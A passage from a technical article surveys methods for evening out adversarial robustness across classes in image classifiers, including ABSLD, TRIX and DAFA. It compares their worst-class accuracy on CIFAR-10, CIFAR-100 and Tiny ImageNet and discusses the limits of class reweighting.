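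Their full method is Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), in which a smaller "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a robust "teacher". A temperature $\tau_k$ for each class controls how sharp the teacher's probabilities are. Suppose the teacher gives a cat probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. After each epoch, the update is

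$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta_\tau\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|},$$

where $R_k$ is the student's loss on class $k$ and $\bar R$ is the average over classes. With $\eta_\tau=0.1$, the class furthest from the average moves by 0.1 per epoch, and a class with above-average loss gets sharper labels.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ABSLD's accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.3% on average and 31.0% on the weakest class, both higher than WAT's or DAFA's in the same experiments. Some of this advantage comes from having a good teacher. RSLAD, a distillation method that uses the same kind of teacher but makes no adjustment for weak classes, reached 51.3% and 25.5%. Adjusting the temperatures therefore raised accuracy on the weakest class by 5.5 points and lowered the average by 1.0, which is still a good trade. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss was smaller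 in every class than with a method that adjusts weights, which suggests that soft labels reduce overfitting.

TRIX changes the attack used in training. An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer, while a targeted one pushes the image towards one chosen class and is usually weaker. TRIX uses untargeted attacks on the weak classes and targeted attacks with random targets on the strong ones. It builds on reweighting by keeping DAFA's class weights and radii. Over five seeds on CIFAR-10, it raised the weakest class from DAFA's 30.2% to 32.7% and lowered the average from 49.5% to 49.1%. Variation between seeds would not easily explain the weakest class's gain.

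The ablation, which uses PGD, tests the mixed attacks separately from DAFA's weights and class-specific radii. Mixing the attacks alone raised the weakest class's accuracy from 26.8% to 28.2%. The weights and radii alone raised it to 36.5%, and combining them with the mixed attacks raised it to 38.9%. Most of the improvement still comes from giving classes different loss weights and radii.

### A hundred classes or more

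None of these ideas has solved the problem on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues measured weakest-class accuracy of 1.3% for TRADES, 1.9% for WAT and 2.3% for DAFA. Medi and colleagues got 2.9% with TRIX. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, no method exceeded 4%.

On Tiny ImageNet, the same paper started from a network that another group had trained with 50 million generated images. That network correctly classified 31.3% of attacked images on average and none in its weakest class. The penalty on the confusion matrix raised accuracy in the weakest class to between 2% and 4%, which is one or two images out of 50.

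Sampling error makes the minimum accuracy over so many classes look worse than it is, but accuracy is also low on the weakest tenth of classes. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues measured 3.2% on these classes for TRADES, 4.0% for DAFA and 5.6% for ABSLD.

Shifting weight between classes is harder on CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many training images as on CIFAR-10 and more similar classes. Many classes are also weak, so extra weight for one often comes from another. If a defender only needs to tell people from vehicles, it may be more sensible to weight the dataset's twenty superclasses, since confusing a boy with a man would then not count as an error. If the defender does need to tell a boy from a man under attack, changing the weights is unlikely to be enough.

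### Weaknesses that class weights can't see

A class adversary uses only one number per class, which can hide differences within the class. A robust accuracy of 30% on cats could mean 30% for every kind of cat photo, or 60% for half of them and zero for the rest. When Tian and colleagues put white backgrounds behind cats, robust accuracy rose by 14 points, so some backgrounds probably make cat photos much more vulnerable than others. An attacker who can choose the photo can exploit this even if all ten classes are equally robust. Group DRO could protect such subgroups, but someone would first have to label them.

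Worst-class accuracy also groups errors only by an image's true class. Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, for example that any road sign shows a higher speed limit. Giving cats more weight can make such attacks easier, since a network that answers "cat" more readily may also give that answer for more attacked dogs. Balance Adversarial Training tries to even out differences both among the classes under attack and among the classes that attacks lead to. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, though, its weakest class had a robust accuracy of only 17.8%, lower than with plain TRADES.

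The protection is also specific to the attack used in training. WAT and CFOL train against small changes to every pixel value, and their regret bounds don't cover stickers, rotations or unusual weather. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports results for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. After ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy against these perturbations is 68.0% on average and 42.6% on the weakest class, and the paper's penalty narrows this gap. But the paper trained those networks against the same kind of perturbation, so the result doesn't show that protection carries over from one kind to another.

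The evidence also comes from small images and fixed lists of classes. The main results for DAFA, TRIX, ABSLD and the confusion-matrix penalty are all on some combination of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and none is for a vision-language model. It isn't obvious how to apply class weights to such a model, because it can compare an image with any text description and has no fixed set of classes to weight.
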